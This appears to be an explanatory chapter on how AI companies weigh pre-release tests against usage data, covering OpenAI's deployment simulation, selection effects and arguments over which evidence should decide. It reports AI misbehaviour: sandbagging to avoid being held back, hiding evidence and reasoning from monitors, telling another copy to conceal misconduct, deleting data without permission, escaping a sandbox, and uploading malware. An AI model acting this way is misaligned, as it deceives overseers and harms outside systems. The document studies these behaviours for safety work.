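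Frequent independent tests can help show when a model got worse. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes about 100 everyday tasks given to leading models each day, at a total cost of less than $50. In a trial in late July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to get worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model. But with so few tasks, each wrong answer lowers a model's score by about a point, and in August ordinary daily variation was enough to reorder the top three models. A one-day dip is therefore little better as evidence than a burst of angry posts. If the dip lasts a week and users report failures on the same kind of task, the company has good reason to look for a fault, even if its own tests still don't show one.

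## OpenAI's replay of past conversations through an unreleased model

OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update, but the company could see it in real use within days. It has since developed a method, called deployment simulation, for testing an unreleased model on the kinds of requests users actually make. OpenAI takes past conversations with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often the reply is faulty. After release, the company can repeat the count on real conversations with the new model to check its forecast.

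### How the method works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, they started with ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. Software removed identifying details, and the researchers picked users' messages at random. For each message, they kept the conversation up to and including it, deleted the rest, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply.

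An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind the researchers wanted to track, they wrote fixed instructions for a grading model, which counted the replies that showed it. They used the share of such replies as their forecast. After the release, they applied the same grading model and instructions to real conversations with GPT-5.4.

Using one grader for both counts makes the comparison fair, but the study then only tests how well the simulation predicts the grader's verdicts. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception, it will miss it in both counts, and the forecast will look accurate.

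The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours. Some involved forbidden content, such as hateful or sexual material, and others involved dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. It left out the API, Codex, large business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the results may not apply to them.

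### Good and bad forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual hard prompts, which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The company has these prompts for only nine kinds of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate of one of these kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Nine of the 13 came from earlier releases that the researchers analysed in hindsight. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

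Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned support for extremism, where the test was saturated because no model failed any prompt. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The simulation also forecasts the rate of each behaviour, which hard prompts can't do directly. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

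| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
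| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast rate was about 21 times too low. It was also far below GPT-5.2's rate, but the behaviour became three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

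Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse. A test of whether the simulation was better gave a p-value of 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

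That verdict depends heavily on a few common behaviours, because the scoring method gives them more weight. Without the row on facts that the model's reasoning contradicts, the total would have favoured the simulation. Without the row on tool results, the simulation would have done much worse. At first, the researchers also recorded GPT-5.2's rate for the false facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was.

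The simulation did best on the behaviours that changed most. Its predictions were more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is useful because a company most needs to know about large changes, but before a release nobody knows which behaviours will change that much.

These forecasts were also not available when OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.4. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The March forecasts were not significantly better than either the hard prompts or the assumption of no change. The final forecasts were better than the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected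 an error in that comparison after seeing the results, so they don't treat it as confirmation.

There is less evidence about the search for new faults. OpenAI knew of only one new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations from these releases, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers' audit found it when they later simulated that release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit detects any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, but one fairly common example, found in hindsight, does not establish this.

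### Separating simulation errors from changes in traffic

A forecast may be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations after the release. The requests were then the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate of misbehaviour had to come from the simulation or from chance. The rest of the error came from the difference between GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's:

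real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate in own conversations) × (rate in own conversations ÷ forecast)

Suppose GPT-5.4's real rate of misbehavior is 30 per 100,000, but the simulated rate is 10 when it replays its own conversations and 12 when it replays GPT-5.2's. The simulation makes the rate three times too low, but using the older conversations raises it slightly, so the forecast is only 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5 times too low. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, a forecast can be accurate even when both errors are large.

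The largest errors for GPT-5.4 came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can reduce errors that come from the simulation, unlike those that come from people changing how they use a model.

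However, GPT-5.4 came only about three months after GPT-5.2, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work if a model gained a major new ability. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

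### Can a model tell a test from real use?

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. To find out how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise tests, the researchers showed it transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It usually recognised the tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

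A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", or thinking about how someone will grade or monitor its work. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of tests for deception and cheating.

If a model behaves well only because it expects someone to check, tests will understate how often it misbehaves in use. It may also hide an ability during tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model learned that a high score would prevent its release and deliberately did poorly in 10.8% of attempts. A company that relied on such a score to argue that a model lacked a dangerous skill could be badly mistaken.

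Usage data can mislead in the same way. A model might behave well where it expects monitoring and badly where it thinks nobody keeps records, such as in a service with strict privacy rules. The company's logs would then mostly show the good behaviour. So far, there is little evidence of this. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies in one sample, and none of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use.

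The problem may become harder to detect as models improve. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that if later models showed much less misbehaviour, they might have learned to hide it. METR was concerned partly because OpenAI had reported attempts by Sol to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR does not think ordinary pre-release tests can settle whether models are hiding misbehaviour, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

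### Simulated tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they run programs, change files and send requests to other computers. If OpenAI let an untested model do this on live systems, the test could delete data or leak secrets. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' response to each command.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees. The stand-in model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and network services it could read but not change. It could also run some commands on the copied code. To check how realistic the results were, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending of the same run and asked which was real. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose the simulated one 50% of the time. GPT-5.4 chose it 11.6% of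 the time when the stand-in had none of these aids, and 49.5% when the stand-in had all of them.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs with these tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. But the original run is less useful when the new model approaches the task very differently. A much more capable model may do this often, so the simulation could be least realistic for the models the company has most to learn about.

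### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published.

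Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from private data, but still useful. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three models and found an average error of 2.44 times, compared with 1.75 times for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Sheahan and Carroll, replaying WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the conversations took place long before that model existed.

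For six behaviours connected with longer work and tool use, such as lying about a tool's results, WildChat's prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader without the reasoning has trouble telling whether the model's answer left out uncertainty expressed there.

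Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four developers. Their ranking agreed with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial scenarios, on 53 of 55 pairs of models. An OpenAI model served as the judge and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll also had no usage records for the other companies' models, so they could check only the results for OpenAI's models against real use.

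### Later models

OpenAI has continued to use deployment simulation. In its GPT-5.6 system card, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would falsely claim to have finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A company that keeps improving the method without keeping the old version for comparison will have few forecasts that anyone can check.

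OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a coding agent inside the company, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase similar in size to the forecast. This supports the method, though some of the replayed runs came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation did not rely entirely on an older model's traffic.

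OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks through both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

The comparison also calls for caution because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. The nearly perfect match between real and simulated conversations that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for newer models working as agents. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, though a model may have suspected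 a test without saying so in its reasoning.

The monitor also identifies misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that had become harder to see. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra recognised that it was being tested in 41.1% of runs at one reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its brief tests were not substantial evidence about how well Astra would behave.

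### What a test of capability would need

These forecasts all concern propensity, not capability. OpenAI writes that the method could simulate "any deployment-time model property", which would include success at users' tasks. But past conversations are a poor guide to a new model's limits, because users chose their requests with an older model in mind and did not yet have the newest tools.

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a serious attack by a skilled user may be much rarer than that. The company still relies on red teaming and other targeted tests for such risks.

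In ChatGPT simulations, the new model also writes only one reply. The researchers tried longer exchanges in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. A single reply may be enough for counting lies or forbidden content, but it can't show whether a model could finish a project that takes hundreds of steps.

To measure capability, a company could collect coding projects that users had abandoned after an older model failed, and restore the code to its state at that time. The new model would then get several attempts, with good elicitation, to finish each project. Programs or experts would have to check the finished work, since the conversation alone may not show whether the code runs.

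The company would also need to rerun the older model on the abandoned projects. Suppose it now completes 15% of them, either by chance or because the tools are better. If the new model completes 40%, the improvement is 25 percentage points, not 40. The company would have to add harder tasks of its own to find abilities that users had not yet thought to try. After release, it could check whether users succeeded at similar projects as often as the test predicted.

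OpenAI already runs a simpler test of this kind. It has new models answer again in ChatGPT conversations where users reported a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. The test partly measures ability, because the model has to know or find the right answer. But it includes only conversations in which earlier models made errors, so it can't show whether Astra fails at requests those models handled well.

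Even a much better version of the replay could only raise the lower bound on what a model can do. It would also reveal little about a skill such as designing a pathogen, because hardly any of the original users would have asked for help with that.

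## Whose use is recorded, and who does the testing

Records of old conversations leave out people who never used the service and requests that nobody thought to make, so a replay of those conversations leaves them out too. Tests also have gaps, because someone has to choose the tasks and recruit the testers. These gaps cause selection effects, which are errors that arise because the cases observed are not a fair sample of the cases of interest. Some make a model look more capable than it is and others make it look less capable, so a company needs to know the direction of each effect before it can correct for it.

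### Experienced users get better results

In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. It took data from one week in February and used Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded. The earlier group succeeded about 5 percentage points more often.

Part of this gap came from their choice of tasks. When Anthropic compared people within the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. When it also controlled for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, the gap was about 4 points. Results from long-standing customers therefore overstate how well newcomers will do. But those results are probably closer to what the model can do when used skilfully, so an average that includes newcomers understates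 its capability.

These figures don't prove that people get better at using Claude with practice because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the data leave out people who signed up a year ago and then gave up. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them succeed 75% of the time and the other half 55%, for an average of 65%. If 10 of the first group and 30 of the second leave within six months, the average for those who remain is (40 × 75% + 20 × 55%) ÷ 60 = 68%, which is 3 points higher even though nobody has improved. Comparing people on the same kind of task removes only part of this effect, because the people who stay may also be better at that task.

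A shift in the mix of users can also change the average success rate. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because more casual users were signing up. But with a 5-point gap in success rates between newcomers and other users, a rise in newcomers from 40% to 60% of conversations would lower the overall rate by only one point.

Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than time since signing up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how well each user understood the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing how to code. Verified successes required firm evidence, such as passing tests. On similar work, novices had verified successes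 in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge.

Some of that gap may come from the measurement. A novice who never runs a test leaves less evidence of success, even if the code works. On a looser measure, which counted partial success and did not require such evidence, the rates were 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the others. Claude also rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for some other reason could make its user look like a novice.

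New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users' logs therefore contain less evidence of what the model can do unsupervised.

### People and products missing from the logs

Anthropic found that use of Claude is concentrated, with the top 20 countries accounting for 48% of it after adjusting for population. In poorer countries, most users are still early adopters, who often do technical work. Their success rates probably overstate how well Claude would serve the wider population there.

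Anthropic's API sample also leaves out use of Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, because it covers only Anthropic's own service. Anthropic's study of Claude Code left out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which it describes as "a substantial share of activity". In the sessions it included, someone could correct Claude's mistakes, so the success rate probably overstates how well Claude does alone.

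Privacy protections also hide some use from researchers. Anthropic's researchers study groups of conversations without reading individual ones, so they can miss a single unusual request among thousands of ordinary ones. OpenAI's replay study left out temporary chats and chats from people who had not let the company use their data. Someone planning a crime has more reason than most to choose those options, so the remaining records probably understate misuse.

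People who run a downloaded model on their own computers send the developer no usage data, and they can remove the model's safeguards. A developer that publishes weights may therefore see only the tamest use of its model, through any hosted version it offers.

Safeguards can hide a capability even when the logs are complete. During some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which ran without the safeguards used on released models, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found that the programs that detect and block cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three main incidents. A customer's log would have shown a blocked request, even though the model was able to carry out the attack. Safeguards might therefore be the reason a company's logs show no successful attacks, so the lack of attacks alone doesn't justify removing them.

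Attackers can also disguise their work. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own. An analyst who judged each conversation separately might have counted many successful security checks and no attacks.

### Publicised successes and unreported failures

When people publicise what a model did for them, the error usually goes the other way and overstates what the model can do. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that a user named Neel Somani solved one of Paul Erdős's problems with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. Terence Tao considered it perhaps the clearest case yet of AI solving an open mathematical problem. But in a post that month, Tao (2026) warned that such reports are strongly biased, because people who make no progress have little reason to announce it, and their posts are less likely to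 spread if they do.

Tao recommended a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records failures as well as successes. Judging by its records, AI tools of the time solved only 1% or 2% of the Erdős problems people tried. With more than 600 problems still open, even that rate would produce about 6 to 12 solutions, enough to make success look common to someone who heard only about them.

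The solved problems were also easier than average. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's view that many of the easier problems had never received serious study. A problem could therefore stay open for 50 years without much effort to solve it. The article adds that several times an AI seemed to have solved a problem listed as open, but someone then found a solution that had already been published.

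In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 groups of results and said it had given its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). That is a rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of those attempted, and that an earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Neither the 6% nor the 45% applies to open problems in general, because each depends on which problems OpenAI chose.

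OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on advice from an independent group of mathematicians and AI researchers on how to publish the results. Giving the number of problems attempted is an improvement. But OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't examine how it obtained most of them.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, notes that announcements also often omit the number of attempts, the human help and the computing cost. The trial of 68 open Erdős problems described earlier shows how much these omissions can matter. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the main test, which cost roughly $20,000, and five with further attempts and larger budgets. The cheapest successful runs for those five cost about $1,600 in total, but Adamczewski and Bloom spent more than $220,000 on all their attempts.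 In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, one expert compares leaving out the failures to reporting a lottery win and only the price of the winning ticket.

A verified proof is still just as strong evidence that the model can produce one. But publicity bias distorts estimates of how often a model succeeds and how much each success costs. A company needs to know both to judge whether an attacker could afford to keep trying.

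### What ten failures can rule out

If one in 100,000 conversations is an attempt at some dangerous task, a million conversations will contain about ten attempts. The model may be able to do the task even if none of them succeeds, but the company might conclude that it can't.

Let *p* be the true chance of success on each attempt. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

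upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If ten attempts all fail, the upper limit on the model's success rate is 26%. A million conversations that include only those ten attempts therefore can't rule out a model that succeeds one time in four. The table gives the limit for other numbers of failures.

| Attempts, all failed | Conversations needed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 95% |
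| 3 | 300,000 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 million | 26% |
| 30 | 3 million | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10 million | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 0.3% |

The true rate may be zero, and the limit is not an estimate of it. But if the rate were 26%, a service with 100 million weekly conversations would have about 1,000 attempts and 260 successes a week.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and competent. If one person made all ten by repeating the same flawed request, they count for little more than one attempt, and the limit rises to 95%. If safeguards blocked seven of the ten, only three tested the model's ability, and the limit is 63%. No number of attempts by amateurs can set a limit for experts.

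The company also has to recognise successes when they happen. If it notices only half of them, the limit for ten attempts doubles to 52%.

Pre-release tests have a similar problem of scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a test typically contains hundreds or thousands of requests, while widely used models handle billions a day. To forecast failures too rare for such a test to catch, the researchers estimated how likely each test request was to bring out the harmful behaviour, then measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

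That is accurate enough for a rough warning, but if the forecast is one harmful answer a week, the actual number could be ten. The forecasts also depended on which requests were in the test, so this method can't make up for leaving out a whole type of request.

### Anthropic's search for missed incidents

Anthropic's test records show that a company can easily miss serious events. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

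Anthropic had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. The AI agent it used to search for the relevant transcripts missed some. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts in August while gathering records for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

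The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This search was much more thorough, but finding all four known incidents is limited evidence of its accuracy. The formula for ten failed attempts, with a missed incident in place of a successful attack, gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, for the share of such incidents that the search would miss. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

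An AI reviewer can also misjudge a transcript that it does read. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the main public library of Python packages, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that these monitors would have missed the incident because they treated the model's claim about the simulation as true. But Anthropic's monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

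### How tasks and testers affect the scores

People who design tests prefer tasks that a computer can score. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that two earlier collections of open mathematics problems included only problems whose answers are hard to find but easy for a program to check, such as a particular network of points. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks that a computer can score, so results on these tasks probably overstate how well a model does on other tasks.

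A strict scoring method can have the opposite effect. Adamczewski and Bloom required proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model might find the right argument but reach its spending limit before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

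Some tests include tasks that nobody could complete. In one of the earlier collections, the designers estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. A model that solved 30% of the collection would therefore have solved between 33% and 50% of the solvable problems. Mistakes in a test can also lower scores, since a model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI funded that benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. This is a reason for caution when comparing its models with competitors', though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained models on those problems.

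Designers also tend to write tasks that have a solution within the rules. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real. Its tests therefore had not shown how recklessly a model might act in that situation. One outside partner had built all four tests that led to incidents. Relying on one supplier for many tests makes them more likely to share a fault.

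The testers' knowledge also matters. If the results from Claude Code apply to testing, a team of novices might see about half as many verified successes as a team with a working knowledge of the subject. A skilled programmer may be a novice when testing a model on chemistry. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate users, so a company may not need leading experts to test ordinary tasks, though it might for attacks that take weeks to plan.

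Testers can make a model look too capable or not capable enough, depending on whose use they are meant to represent. Results from experts will overstate what an amateur could achieve with the model, and results from amateurs will understate what an expert could achieve. Testers who have only a few days will get results that understate what either group could achieve. Refusals to take part can also skew the results, as in METR's second trial, where the absence of many of the developers who relied most on AI made AI look less useful.

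A model scores too high on test material it has seen in training. Open problems avoid this at first because no solution exists to memorise, but published solutions will eventually enter later models' training data. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining problems will tend to be the hardest, so later scores will understate progress if readers compare them with scores on the original set.

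A project called First Proof uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but never posted online. In its second round, four AI systems tried ten such problems, and Tao reports that expert referees accepted at least one solution to seven of them. Counting a problem as solved if any of four systems succeeds overstates what one system can do. With only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval for that 70% success rate is also wide, from about 35% to 93%.

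### Corrections and what they can't repair

A company can correct for an unrepresentative mix of users by reweighting its results. It calculates the success rate for each group, multiplies it by that group's share of the population of interest, and adds up the results:

estimated success rate = sum of (group's share of population × group's success rate)

Suppose novices succeed 15% of the time and make up 10% of recorded sessions, while everyone else succeeds 30% of the time. The logs show a success rate of 28.5%. If half the staff at a hospital considering the model are novices, the reweighted estimate is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 30% = 22.5%.

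Reweighting works only if the novices in the logs resemble those at the hospital. If the least successful novices have already stopped using the model, the 22.5% estimate is still too high. If the logs contain no novices, reweighting is impossible. Having very few is almost as bad, because with 20 novice sessions, the typical random error in their success rate is about 8 points.

A stratified sample takes a set number of conversations from each group, so that small groups are included. A company can also use one to check its search for dangerous events. Reviewers can read all the conversations that a program flagged, plus a random sample of those it didn't flag, to see what the program missed.

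The second part of that check is weak for very rare events. In Anthropic's larger search, about 472 million transcripts were never flagged. If reviewers read 3,000 of them at random and found no incidents, the formula would still allow a rate of up to 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts. Reviewers could learn from such a sample that a program often misses incidents, but they would almost certainly not find the last five. No sample of a company's records can include an attack on a computer that sends the company no data.

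Randomised access can separate the effect of experience with a model from the effect of who keeps using it. A company could choose people at random to receive a model six months before others, then give both groups the same test. It would have to test the people who had stopped using the model too, because leaving them out would mix the two effects again. The results would still apply only to people willing to take part, and a newer model might have replaced the one in the study by then. A company also could not responsibly give a model without safeguards to suspected attackers chosen at random.

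Giving real users fixed tasks removes the effect of users choosing their own. A company could invite a random sample of customers to complete the same set of tasks and have experts grade the results. It could also give the tasks to the model alone, to measure how much the users improved or worsened the results. However, people may put less effort into an assigned task than into their own work, and they lack the background knowledge they have about their own projects. The results also don't show which tasks users would normally bring to the model.

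In tests of misuse, the volunteers would have to stand in for people who would never join such a study. A company can recruit volunteers with similar skills and give them a harmless task that requires the same steps as the harmful one, but it has to guess how skilled the real attackers are and how long they would keep trying.

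## Which evidence should decide: the arguments, company policies and laws

Better samples and fairer tests prevent some conflicts between tests and usage data, but when a conflict remains, a company has to act on one source or the other. Almost everyone thinks both kinds of evidence count, but people disagree about which should take priority. Their answers depend largely on how quickly a mistake would cause harm and whether the company could undo it.

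### Letting tests decide

The main argument for relying on tests is that usage data may come too late. Older high-risk industries developed safety practices gradually by learning from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that this may not work for AI. Some harms, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, could be irreversible or global and leave little chance to learn from them. Models may also gain dangerous abilities before anyone has built adequate safeguards.

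Monitoring shortens the delay but doesn't remove it, because someone has to understand a warning and act on it. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a news article from 日本時事新聞, describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. An attacker using a public service could do a lot of damage in that time.

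A company that publishes a model's weights may get no warning, since people can run the model on their own computers. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) consider tests without safeguards especially important for such models, because users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. Bowen and colleagues consider it clearly unsafe to publish the weights if those tests find a dangerous ability, even if the model reliably refuses harmful requests.

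Letting tests decide may lead a company to restrict a model needlessly. Filters block students and researchers, and the limits on Mythos Preview kept it from most defenders as well as attackers. Monitoring also uses computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. These problems could continue indefinitely, because as models improve, existing tests become too easy to rule out a danger. A company that considers only tests would then have to keep its safeguards until someone built a harder test.

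Holding a model back prevents the public from misusing it, but also keeps the company from learning how the public would use it. For example, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### Letting use decide

The opposing argument is that tests are too unlike real use to settle much. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "learning from iterative deployment" among the company's principles. This means releasing models in stages and using what happens at each stage to improve the next.

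OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. When OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access, the model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It also found that models that did better on the new tests behaved more safely in real use.

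This is good evidence that use can reveal faults that tests miss. But OpenAI learned mostly about propensity, because the model was pursuing its tasks in ways that nobody had approved. A model has many chances to do that in ordinary work, but very few to show whether it could help someone build a weapon.

Tests also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues point out that attackers get better scaffolds, so a company may need stronger safeguards even if its model stays the same. The problem would be worse for a model that kept learning from its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users object when it refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less often, until the results of its original refusal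 tests no longer reflect its behavior.

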